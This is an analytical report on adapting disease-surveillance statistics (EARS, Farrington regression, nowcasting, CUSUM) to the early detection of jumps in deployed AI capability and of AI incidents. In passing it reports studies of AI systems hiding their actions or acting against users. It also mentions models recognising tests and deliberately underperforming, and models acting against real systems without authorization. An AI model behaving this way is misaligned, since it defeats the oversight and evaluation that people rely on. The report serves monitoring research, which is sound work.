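# Statistical early warning for sudden jumps in deployed AI capability

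## Outbreak surveillance and the AI events it might detect

Syndromic surveillance is a method for detecting disease outbreaks early. Health departments track symptoms and behavior, such as emergency visits for vomiting, sales of stomach medicine or absences from work, and look for unusual rises before any doctor or laboratory has confirmed a diagnosis. The practice is routine in the United States, where 85% of emergency departments send data to the national program, often within 24 hours of a visit, according to *About NSSP* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

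In 2026 several research groups proposed monitoring AI in a similar way. AI use leaves traces in data that people collect for other purposes, on software flaws, fraud, jobs and accidents. A sudden gain in AI capability or a wave of misuse might show up in that data. It is an open question whether either would show up early and clearly enough to act on.

### One alarm in New York

New York City's health department started its outbreak surveillance system in November 2001. Every day, emergency departments sent it the age, sex, home ZIP code and chief complaint of the previous day's patients, and a program sorted the complaints into vomiting, diarrhea, fever, respiratory trouble and other. On February 16 and 17, 2004, the hospitals logged 1,803 cases of vomiting and 942 of diarrhea, compared with expected baselines of 1,487 and 729. These excesses of 21% and 29% set off a citywide alarm.

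An alarm like this gives no information about the cause, so somebody has to investigate. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, describes the investigation. The department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and got back samples from ten children, many of which were inadequate for testing. On March 24 it learned that four of the five samples sent for viral testing contained a norovirus, which outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested.

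Between November 2001 and August 2004, the system produced 236 alarms for stomach illness but caught none of the 49 outbreaks that the department investigated after hearing of them by other routes. In 36 of those outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so the data contained little or no sign of them. Balter and colleagues concluded that the method can supplement ordinary reporting but can't replace it.

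New York City's syndromic surveillance did have one clear success. After the blackout of August 14, 2003, diarrhea rose in all of the city's data streams, which covered emergency visits, pharmacy sales and worker absences. Such agreement matters because each stream is so unspecific. As *Evaluation of school absenteeism data for early outbreak detection, New York City* points out, one stream can support or contradict another. Investigators then telephoned patients. Among those aged 13 and over, patients with diarrhea had 4.8 times the odds of having eaten seafood since the power failed, compared with other patients, and 2.7 times the odds of having eaten meat. Marx, Rodriguez and colleagues (2006), in *Diarrheal illness detected through syndromic surveillance after a massive power outage*, suspected spoiled food and judged that the illness would have gone undetected without the surveillance.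 One would hope for the method to work with AI in roughly this situation, where an event is sudden and widespread but each case is too ordinary for anyone to report.

### Deciding on the day and deciding afterwards

New York's alarms are examples of prospective detection, in which the analyst decides as each observation arrives whether something has changed. Retrospective detection, which looks for changes in a completed series, is much easier, as one of the city's missed outbreaks shows.

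A stomach virus struck 150 children at a grade school, and 65 of them went to one emergency department that was not part of the surveillance system. The health department later obtained that hospital's data and ran its usual daily analysis on them. For the first day, the analysis showed six diarrhea cases in the school's ZIP code, where 0.2 were expected. An excess that large is very unlikely by chance, but it would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local alarms of those years, and Balter and colleagues doubt that anyone would have followed it up. Analyzing only children aged 5 to 17 gave a stronger series of signals over two days, but nobody knew beforehand to watch that age group. Running every combination of four age groups and three definitions of stomach illness each day would have added 296 alarms a year.

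Finding in hindsight that a change "would have been visible" is weak evidence that a working system would have caught it. A fairer test is to replay old data one day at a time. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* did this with a year of medical visits for diarrhea in New York, and listed only signals strong enough that chance alone would produce about one a year (a probability of 0.0027, or 1 in 365, on any day). Even a replay makes the method look somewhat better than it is if the analyst chose the series and settings after seeing the data. The same caution applies to any claim made in hindsight that a statistic flagged an AI event, including claims about the rise in software vulnerability disclosures after April 2026.

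### Three targets

Deployed capability is what AI systems can do in actual use, whether by customers, developers or attackers. It can lag behind laboratory test results, since a model may pass a test months before anyone puts it to work. It can also exceed what a model's developer has demonstrated, when users get more out of an old model by giving it better tools. A jump is an abrupt change in deployed capability.

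An AI event might appear in surveillance data as a step in level or as a lasting rise in the rate of growth. In a step, a new model lets people do something that earlier models could not, and the affected data stream moves to a higher level and stays there. A rise in the growth rate is harder to catch early. Suppose a monthly count starts at 100 and normally grows by 2 a month, then starts growing by 4 a month. The count is 2 above its baseline after one month and 12 above after six. Random variation in a count this size is around 10 in either direction, even if the events are independent of each other. The excess in a single month therefore takes about half a year to become as large as ordinary noise, whereas a step of 30 would stand out in its first month.

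A wave of misuse can occur without any change in capability. A criminal group might work out how to commit a fraud with a model that has been public for a year, and the method might then spread. Authorities would want to know about this, but they would respond by looking for the criminals and blocking the method, whereas a capability jump would lead them to examine the models. The two events can look the same in a single data stream, so the best way to tell them apart is probably to compare several unrelated streams. A real gain in the ability to find software flaws, for example, should help defenders and researchers as well as attackers, and should appear in several streams, while a new fraud method should increase reports of that fraud and little else.

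### From capability to data

Once a capability exists, people gain access to it and use it, the use has effects, someone records those effects, and someone publishes the record. An analyst gets a number only at the last step, and the signal can go wrong at every step before it.

What surveillance can detect depends first on who has access to a model. A developer may withhold a model or release it to only a few customers, which delays any sign of it in outside data, and a few hundred users will hardly change a national statistic. A price cut or a free version can also give millions of people an old capability, and downstream counts then rise much as they would after a jump in capability.

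Adoption also takes time. Companies have to rebuild their procedures and attackers have to learn new tools, so a sudden jump in capability may appear in the data as a gradual rise. An analyst who sees a gradual rise therefore can't safely infer whether capability jumped or began growing faster. More spending and more users also look like a jump in capability, because twice as many people using the same system will produce about twice as many effects.

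The effects of a jump in AI capability may be weak because safeguards and defenders limit them, or may appear late because an intruder stays hidden for months. They are also mixed with effects unrelated to AI. For example, a recession can cut hiring, and a new payment system can attract fraud.

Someone then has to notice the event and record it in categories that somebody else drew up earlier. In two of New York's missed outbreaks, hospital staff had logged the patients under a group code such as "school incident", which the program could not translate into a syndrome. *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance*, from New York University's Machine Learning for Good Laboratory, notes that a threat with unfamiliar symptoms ends up in the existing groups, and the signal is often lost. The same would happen to a report of a cloned-voice scam on a fraud form with no box for AI. Automated monitoring doesn't remove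 the dependence on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Publication adds a delay that varies widely by subject. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that self-driving car events took a mean of 170 days to be reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news stories. A database that clears a backlog in one month will also show a false surge in incidents.

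Much of this fits in one line of arithmetic. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say that a raw count of AI incidents mixes three factors: exposure, meaning the amount of use or opportunity behind the count; the frequency of harm per unit of exposure; and the propensity of people to observe and report it. As a rough model,

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share that someone records.*

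Doubling any one factor doubles the count. A capability jump would usually change the middle factor, but it may also raise exposure, since people use better systems more.

The most careful attempt so far to rule out increased discussion as the cause of a rise in reported AI incidents is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute. The study collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X and used language models to filter and score them for cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes or hid what they were doing. After merging duplicates, it counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion doesn't seem to explain the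 rise. Increased use still could, because if many more people let AI agents work unattended over that winter, incidents would multiply even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. The study's post counts don't measure how many agents were running.

### Why not just test the models?

Outside testers can't examine a model that its developer keeps in-house, or a stolen copy in the hands of attackers. Both count toward deployed capability as soon as somebody uses them, and their effects can reach public data even if nobody admits the model exists. This is the argument for using indirect signals, which are data streams that reflect the effects of AI use without testing any system.

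Tests also differ from real use. Sidhu and colleagues write that testing before release cannot predict some failures, including those caused by emergent behavior, adversarial attacks and unanticipated uses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it could. Fraud reports and vulnerability counts do not have this last problem.

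The argument from secrecy is, I think, stronger than it first looks only where there are outside victims.

Attackers do not announce what they do, and the law requires little disclosure from anyone else. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities within 2 to 15 days, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the California and New York laws require public disclosure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior, far more than the public knew of. People who lose money or data may file a report even when the attacker and the AI company stay silent. But an episode that harmed nobody outside the company would produce no such report, and indirect signals would miss it too.

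Where a tester has access, testing is better in almost every other respect. The tester knows which model produced the result and how many attempts it made, so exposure and reporting are no longer problems. Testing can also take place before release, while an indirect signal appears only after there have been effects. A test can identify the capability, but a count of effects cannot, just as a count of vomiting patients could not identify norovirus. It makes sense to use counts to prompt tests, as in New York, where the count prompted the laboratory work. Trends in scores on benchmarks, the standard form of such tests, also offer a direct check on whether an alarm reflects a real gain.

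### Proposals and working systems

Abraham and colleagues made the most explicit proposal to apply public health methods to AI incidents, with corrections for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. They would leave the final judgment to human experts. Sean McGregor, a co-author of that study, urged a workshop at the US standards agency NIST in May 2026 to build "nowcasting" measures, which estimate the present level of incidents from incomplete reports. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor called this possible "but also super hard". Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest looking beyond posts to indirect traces, such as signs of market manipulation by AI agents accumulating money.

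A rival approach, drawn from intelligence work, uses judgment instead of statistics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators, among them deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and grades the situation from Level 0 to Level 5. In August 2026 the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents in which AI models had acted against real systems without authorization. The institute found five of the seven indicators across those incidents. Its description of Level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, so the grade depends heavily on how one reads each case.

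All of these proposals concern harm or misbehavior, and none aims to detect a jump in deployed capability. No public body appears to monitor for such jumps using a baseline and an alarm threshold fixed in advance. AI companies screen the traffic on their own services, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organization can see all the signs of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no validated method for monitoring AI after release.

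The most similar system in operation is the Loss of Control Observatory, which grew out of the work on X posts. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience manages it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has an entry in its incident monitor titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

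Yet Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already counted 319 incidents in the month to March 12, or about ten a day, the same daily rate as in July. The observatory's total for 2026 was 1,664 when it published the July figure. If that total covers January through July, the five months before June averaged 240 incidents. Unless the observatory changed how it counted incidents during the year, July was somewhat high and June was unusually low.

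## Estimating the expected level of incidents

A count of 306 incidents in July is high only relative to the number expected. Detection methods therefore start from a baseline, the count expected if nothing had changed, and measure how far the latest count is above it. A baseline that is too low causes false alarms in ordinary months, while one that is too high or too uncertain hides real jumps.

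Epidemiologists have refined their methods for estimating baselines since the 1960s, mostly on diseases with years of fairly steady records. AI incident data have short records, small counts and fast growth, all of which cause problems for the standard methods.

### The last seven days

The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) needs very little past data. Its simplest version, C1, computes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts and raises an alarm if today's count exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations. C2 skips the two days before today so that an outbreak already under way does not raise the baseline. C3 combines the C2 results from three days.

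If the data followed a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the analyst knew exactly, chance would push a value above the three-standard-deviation limit about once in 740 days. But seven baseline values give only rough estimates of both, and *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) puts the true false alarm rate at 1.55%, or once in 65 days. Small counts can raise the rate further. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline values are two 1s and five 2s, so the limit lies just above 3 and four cases set off an alarm. In a Poisson process, where events occur independently at a constant average rate, a series with that mean produces four or more cases 9.5% of the time.

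Many AI series are even smaller. The self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database average about 0.6 a month. If every baseline period has zero incidents, the standard deviation is zero and the test does not work. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) points out that setting a minimum standard deviation of 0.2 helps little, because a single case is then five standard deviations above the mean.

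Tokars and colleagues tested changes to C2 by adding artificial cases to real medical records, always setting the threshold so that 1% of days raised an alert. In military clinics, the original C2 detected 40.6% of the artificial increases. Detection rose to 79.4% when they raised the minimum standard deviation to 1, lengthened the baseline to 28 days and adjusted for the clinic's total visits that day. It rose to 82.0% when they also compared weekdays only with weekdays. In hospital emergency departments, the best combination of changes raised detection from 40.2% to 64.8%. The longer baseline helped by making the estimate of the standard deviation more stable; it did not improve the estimate of the mean.

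### Regression on earlier years

A plain average ignores the seasonal patterns and trends in a longer history. In 1963 Serfling and colleagues modeled deaths from pneumonia and influenza as the sum of a constant, a straight-line trend, and yearly sine and cosine waves. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023) describe two drawbacks of this model in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*. The analyst has to decide which past epidemics to remove before fitting it, and it assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance, which small counts don't have.

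Farrington and colleagues published a more automatic method in 1996, and it became the usual choice at European health institutes. With typical settings, it works like this for a given week:

1. Take the counts for the same calendar week and the three weeks on either side of it, in each of the past five years. These 35 values all come from the same season, so the model needs no seasonal term.
2. Fit a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count changes steadily with time.
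3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, which were probably outbreaks, and fit again.
4. Drop the trend if it is not statistically significant, if there are fewer than three years of data, or if it leads to a forecast above every past count.
5. Calculate an upper limit for this week, allowing for chance variation and for error in the fitted line, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds it.

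Allévius and Höhle apply a simplified version to monthly cases of meningococcal disease in Germany, using three years of history. The alarm limit for January 2008 was 21.1 cases, or about 24 with formulas better suited to skewed counts. The actual count was 13, so there was no alarm.

In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, but disease counts usually vary more than that because one case leads to others. AI incident counts probably do too, since criminals copy successful scams and one news story prompts the next. Farrington's regression therefore lets the variance be a multiple of the mean, and the negative binomial distribution describes counts with this extra variation. If the mean monthly count is 100, the standard deviation is 10 when the multiple is 1 and 20 when it is 4, so an excess of 30 would be unusual in the first case but not in the second.

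Noufaily and colleagues revised the method in 2013. Their version uses the whole history except the most recent 26 weeks, which it leaves out so that a slow outbreak does not raise the baseline it is compared with. A seasonal factor divides the year into ten periods. The method discounts only the most extreme past weeks and calculates its limit from the negative binomial distribution. In *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014) ran both versions on German salmonella reports for 2011. The revised version raised fewer alarms and still detected the summer outbreak.

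Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on simulated weekly series with known outbreaks. Six of them show the range:

| Method | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that fell in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 25.1% |
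| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Seasonal Poisson regression | 3.3% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |

The two seasonal regressions differ only in how much spread they assume around the mean, yet the Poisson version gives nearly five times as many false alarms. The test somewhat favors the negative binomial version, because Bédubourg and Le Strat generated their data from a model of that form. The newer methods also do better than Farrington's original algorithm on real records. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, which covers 959 diseases, the original typically has about twice the false-positive rate of two later algorithms, one of which uses the negative binomial distribution.

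Pooling data from similar series can help estimate the expected level when each record is short. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extended the revised Farrington method to sick leave at many companies, using one negative binomial model for all of them with an adjustment for each site. A similar model might suit AI incidents split by country or industry, where no single series is long enough.

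### Exposure as a term in the model

Logarithms turn the product of exposure, harm rate and recorded share into a sum, so the usual regression is

*log(expected count) = log(exposure) + trend + covariates.*

Statisticians call the first term an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at one rather than estimated, so doubling the miles driven doubles the expected count, and the remaining terms describe the rate per mile. The trend is a constant plus a coefficient times the date. A coefficient of 0.05 per month means the rate grows by about 5% a month. Covariates are other measurable influences on the count, such as season, holidays or press attention.

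Self-driving cars in California make a convenient example, because companies that test them there must report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues count 23.4 million autonomous miles and 39 database incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. An average month of about 490,000 miles then has an expected count of 0.8, and the busiest month, with 1.05 million miles, has one of 1.75. Under a Poisson model, chance produces three or more incidents about one time in 20 in the average month and one time in four in the busiest. The same count is mildly suspicious in one month and ordinary in the other. (The rate itself is rough, since the miles are all Californian and some of the incidents happened elsewhere.)

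Few AI systems have a direct measure of use comparable to a car's odometer, so analysts usually have to find a proxy. If the proxy grows faster than actual use, the calculated incident rate can fall even though the systems are no safer.

A covariate that corrects for reporting bias can also hide a real increase in incidents. During a severe E. coli outbreak in Germany in 2011, doctors tested more patients with stomach illness, and reported campylobacter infections rose, probably without any increase in actual disease. Salmon and colleagues describe a model with a special term for those weeks. Adjusting for the number of tests would have been better, but the German system records only positive results. Press attention could inflate AI incident counts in the same way, but a real jump in capability would also attract the press. If a model includes press attention as a covariate and attributes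 the extra incidents to it, the model will remove the signal along with the bias. Incident counts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Reports that have not arrived yet

The most recent incident counts are always incomplete. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers additions to the AI Incident Database up to the end of January 2026, lists 31 incidents dated December and 13 dated January, an apparent fall of 58%.

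Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing each count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that stage. If the database normally has 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month and 80% a month later, January's estimate is 13 ÷ 0.4, or about 33, and December's is 31 ÷ 0.8, or about 39, a difference well within chance. The estimates are sensitive to the assumed shares. If the database normally has only 30% by the end of the month, January's estimate becomes 43, which is higher than December's instead of lower. The correction also magnifies noise, because at a share of 40% each additional January report adds 2.5 incidents to the estimate.

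All of this assumes that delays stay about the same over time, which may not be true of a database with a few editors. Of the 108 incidents in Atherton's list, 45 carry dates before November 2025, the oldest from February 2020. If editors spend a month adding old scam incidents, the delay pattern changes and the next nowcast will be inaccurate.

Abraham and colleagues corrected both of the series they studied for reporting delays. For deepfakes, 97.7% of incidents since 2021 had reached the database within four months, and the correction multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. For self-driving cars, delays average 170 days, though the fitted curve implies a median of about 17. The curve also implies that nearly a fifth of incidents take more than six months to appear, but the correction covers only the last six months.

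### Why fast growth makes a poor baseline

In a fast-growing series, past counts are lower than the present one, so the baseline has to include a forecast of growth, and a moving window doesn't include one. A count that grows by exactly 10% a month always lies 2.1 standard deviations above the mean of its previous seven months. At 40% a month it lies just over 3 above, and C1 would raise an alarm every month even though the growth rate had never changed. The incidents of AI misbehavior that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected from X last winter grew by roughly 40% a month. Slower growth also makes a real jump harder to detect, because it increases the standard deviation.

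Farrington's original method includes a trend, but its fourth step removes the trend whenever the forecast exceeds every past count. This is a sensible precaution for salmonella, because its counts don't reach a new high every month. If an AI series does reach a new high every month, removing the trend drops the expected level back to an average of earlier years, and alarms become continuous. According to Zareie and colleagues, the revised method keeps the trend unless data are very sparse, but the software that Salmon and colleagues describe still applies the older tests.

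Because the revised method omits the latest 26 weeks, keeping the trend means extrapolating it six months ahead. A series growing by 10% a month rises by 77% in that time. An analyst who estimates its growth at 8% a month will set the baseline 10% too low, and the error would be larger if the series' growth were speeding up.

A jump may itself be a change in the growth rate. A trend flexible enough to follow that change will include the jump in the expected level, so the system will miss it, while a rigid trend will cause false alarms at every ordinary change in growth. Disease surveillance has decades of data for estimating how much a trend normally varies, but AI incident records cover a few years at most.

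### What one incident is

A baseline also requires a unit that means the same thing throughout the series. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Its editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. In Atherton's list, a set of fake investment ads that reportedly defrauded 5,000 Swedes is one incident, and so is an Ottawa couple's loss to a fake Elon Musk. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lets editors list a campaign and some of its parts as separate incidents when both are useful. This helps readers find cases, but it makes the total depend partly on how finely editors divide events into incidents.

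Incidents can also be hard to date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud over a period with no clear start or end. Database editors use the date of the event if they can, then the date of the first harm, then that of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. When they use the publication date, the reporting delay appears to be zero. The choice of date can also reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of self-driving car incidents rose over the years when they dated incidents by when they happened, but fell when they used the dates of the news reports.

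Editors also merge and correct old records, so today's database differs from the one an analyst would have had in 2022. A fair test on past data has to use the archived snapshots.

The obvious second source is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which Paeth and colleagues describe as an index of similar public reports compiled by a different method. A rise in both collections may therefore only mean that newspapers wrote more about AI. Mandatory reports from companies would be a more independent check, and California requires them for self-driving cars.

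### Six phases and a test in California

In February 2026, Atherton declared deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a roundup that listed incidents but did not estimate their rate. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite the episode in their April 2026 paper as a reason to make such declarations more carefully.

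One study proposes that experts assign each type of incident to one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means that incidents continue at a stable level. Each phase has its own policy response, from passive monitoring to audits and enforcement. The study also tested whether statistics alone could assign the phases, using the distance of each month's incident count from its long-run mean and the slope of the count over three months.

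The first trial covered 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. No incidents occurred in 57% of the 128 months. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days, so the study could compare the database with an official count from 2019 onward.

The collision reports and the database hardly agreed. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, and shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised this only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A search for change points, where a series shifts to a new average, found five in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended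 operations in October 2023, its reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database recorded more incidents because the suspension and the accident that led to it were in the news.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the comparison was designed. Even if the database held a random sample of about one in 15 California collisions, the correlation would be only about 0.4, assuming that monthly collisions average ten with a standard deviation of five. The database also includes Teslas and cars in other states. In 46 of the months compared, the database has no incidents, which puts those months in a phase that the collision series never enters, so they could not have matched. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database may therefore contain slightly more information than a kappa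 of 0.062 suggests, but not enough to base an alarm on.

The paper also misstates the length of the overlap. It counts 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that span has 74. The starting date seems right, because the analysis of Cruise places October 2023 at position 57, which is correct if January 2019 is position zero. Eighty-five months from then would run to January 2026, almost a year after the database series ends. If the 11 extra months were empty and so could not match, removing them would raise the agreement from 15.3% to 17.6%, which would not change the conclusion.

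A second error matters more for the phases. The study gives 0.3 standard deviations above the mean as the threshold between "mitigated" and "unmitigated", but the shares it reports match its sensitivity check's results for thresholds of 0.5 or higher. Because the counts are so small, a month with a single incident falls between the two thresholds. Switching from one to the other reclassifies 26 months, a fifth of the record, so whether the harm counts as under control depends on how single-incident months are classified.

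Abraham and colleagues also report that incidents per mile fell while raw counts stayed flat, and infer that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing danger. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so their data are compatible with either a falling or an unchanged rate.

### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

The second trial covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues used stars given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for exposure, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars work as bookmarks, so they indicate interest in a tool but not how many people run it or use it for fraud. They also leave out commercial services.

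The study fitted a negative binomial regression with this offset, a curved trend and Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. It then tested the residuals for change points and found the decisive one in March 2022. Over the 43 months from that point, the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean. Raw incident counts did not surge until 2023, so the authors conclude that the adjustment revealed a shift about a year before the raw counts did.

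The analysis used data up to September 2025, so this result does not show early warning. The trend curve, the effect of attention and the long-run mean all depend on data that an analyst in 2022 could not have had. The database recorded about 0.3 incidents a month before October 2021 and 0.7 a month from then until the end of 2022. Six months at the higher rate would have produced about four incidents instead of the usual two. At the earlier rate, four or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so no reasonable alarm would have gone off in 2022.

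The date of the break also depends on the settings. With a smaller penalty for extra change points, the March 2022 break disappears, and the adjusted risk first rises above its 2017–2020 level in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose sharply. Changing how quickly the stars lose their weight moves the break to February 2022 or September 2021. The claim that risk never came back down depends on the penalty too, since the smaller penalty puts the adjusted risk for February to September 2025 close to its long-run mean. The finding that deepfake incidents are more common now than before 2022 holds under all these settings, but the raw counts already show it.

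Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Roop's GitHub repository was created on May 28, 2023, and FaceFusion's on August 17, 2023. In their appendix, they call Roop the tool behind the "2023 viral explosion". The programs could help explain a rise in 2023, but not one that began more than a year before they appeared. This mistake is easy to make with change points found in hindsight, because some event nearly always falls close enough to the break to serve as an explanation.

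The study's evidence on policy is even weaker. It compares the three months before TikTok's August 2020 rule change with the three months after, and finds that the change significantly reduced deepfake risk. At the incident rates of that period, those six months would contain about two incidents in total.

### The authors as experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics applied to an incident database cannot determine the phase of a risk, and that people who know the technology must interpret the results. They go further in their abstract for ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, writing that expert reading of the same data "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

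The authors acted as the experts. They removed the Tesla incidents, focused on California, read the reports and identified three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They deliberately excluded company safety reports. However, the same paper analyzes the official collision data, so they were not blind to the answer. They also had no separate panel and set no rule in advance for what would count as a match.

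The result is unimpressive by the paper's own standard. The first event predates the comparison period. The official change points closest to the other two are December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months away. The statistical method had also found two of the five official change points, both to the exact month. The paper acknowledges that its reading identifies changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

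Their general point may still be right. Someone who knew that Cruise had stopped driving would not have mistaken the news coverage of October 2023 for a rise in collisions, and a regression on the incident counts would not include that information. A proper test would give several outsiders the database as it stood at successive dates, have each of them name the phase independently, and open the collision reports only afterwards.

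## Cumulative-sum detectors

EARS and Farrington's method mostly judge each new count by itself. If a stream's average rises from 10 reports a week to 15, few single weeks will look extreme, but several high weeks close together are strong evidence of a rise. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up that evidence and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It has since become the most common time-based method in syndromic surveillance, according to the review *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*.

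### From one count to a running sum

Suppose weekly counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, with mean λ₀ up to some unknown week and mean λ₁ after it. The probability of a count x at mean λ is e^(−λ) λˣ / x!. Dividing the probability at λ₁ by the probability at λ₀ cancels the x!, and the logarithm of what remains is

*x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀).*

This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the count fits the higher rate better and negative when it fits the baseline better. Because the weekly counts are independent, the evidence for a change that began in a given week is the sum of the ratios from that week on.

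The analyst doesn't know when the change began, so the natural measure is the largest sum over all possible starting weeks. There is no need to compute every one of them. A positive total from earlier weeks adds to the case for a change, so the best starting week stays where it was. A negative total only weakens the case, so it is better to drop it and start again from zero. This gives Page's rule:

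*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)), starting from S₀ = 0,*

with an alarm as soon as Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The user has three things to choose, which *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks* lists as the background rate, the size of the rise worth detecting, and the acceptable average time between false alarms.

### Eleven weeks by hand

For example, a detector with a baseline of 10 a week, tuned to a rise to 15, adds 0.405x − 5 to its sum each week, where x is that week's count and 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5. The sum rises when the count is 13 or more and falls otherwise. The threshold is set at 6.25, the logarithm of 520, which is the number of weeks in ten years. In the invented counts below, the true rate rises to 15 after week 5.

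| Week | Count | Contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 14 | +0.68 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 18 | +2.30 | 4.46 |
| 9 | 11 | −0.54 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 17 | +1.89 | 5.82 |
| 11 | 15 | +1.08 | 6.90 |

The alarm comes in week 11, the sixth week at the higher rate. No single count reaches 20, so a limit of three standard deviations above the baseline (19.5) would have produced no alarm. The cumulative sum was last zero in week 5, which gives investigators an estimate of when the change began.

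### Guarantees

The threshold of h = 6.25 comes from a theorem that the average run length, the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, is at least e^h. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains the theorem by treating CUSUM as a series of tests. A new test starts every week and multiplies together the likelihood ratios from that week on, and CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as one of the tests reaches e^h. If nothing has changed, each test has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching e^h, which is 1 in 520 here. Lorden proved in 1971 that this bound makes the average wait for an alarm at least 520 weeks.

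Lorden's other result concerns detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm. The delay depends on when the change comes and on the counts before it, so Lorden took the worst case of both. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the sum is at zero. Lorden showed that as the required run length grows, CUSUM's worst-case delay is, to a first approximation, the shortest any method can achieve. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly the shortest for any required run length. Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the analyst knows λ₀ and λ₁.

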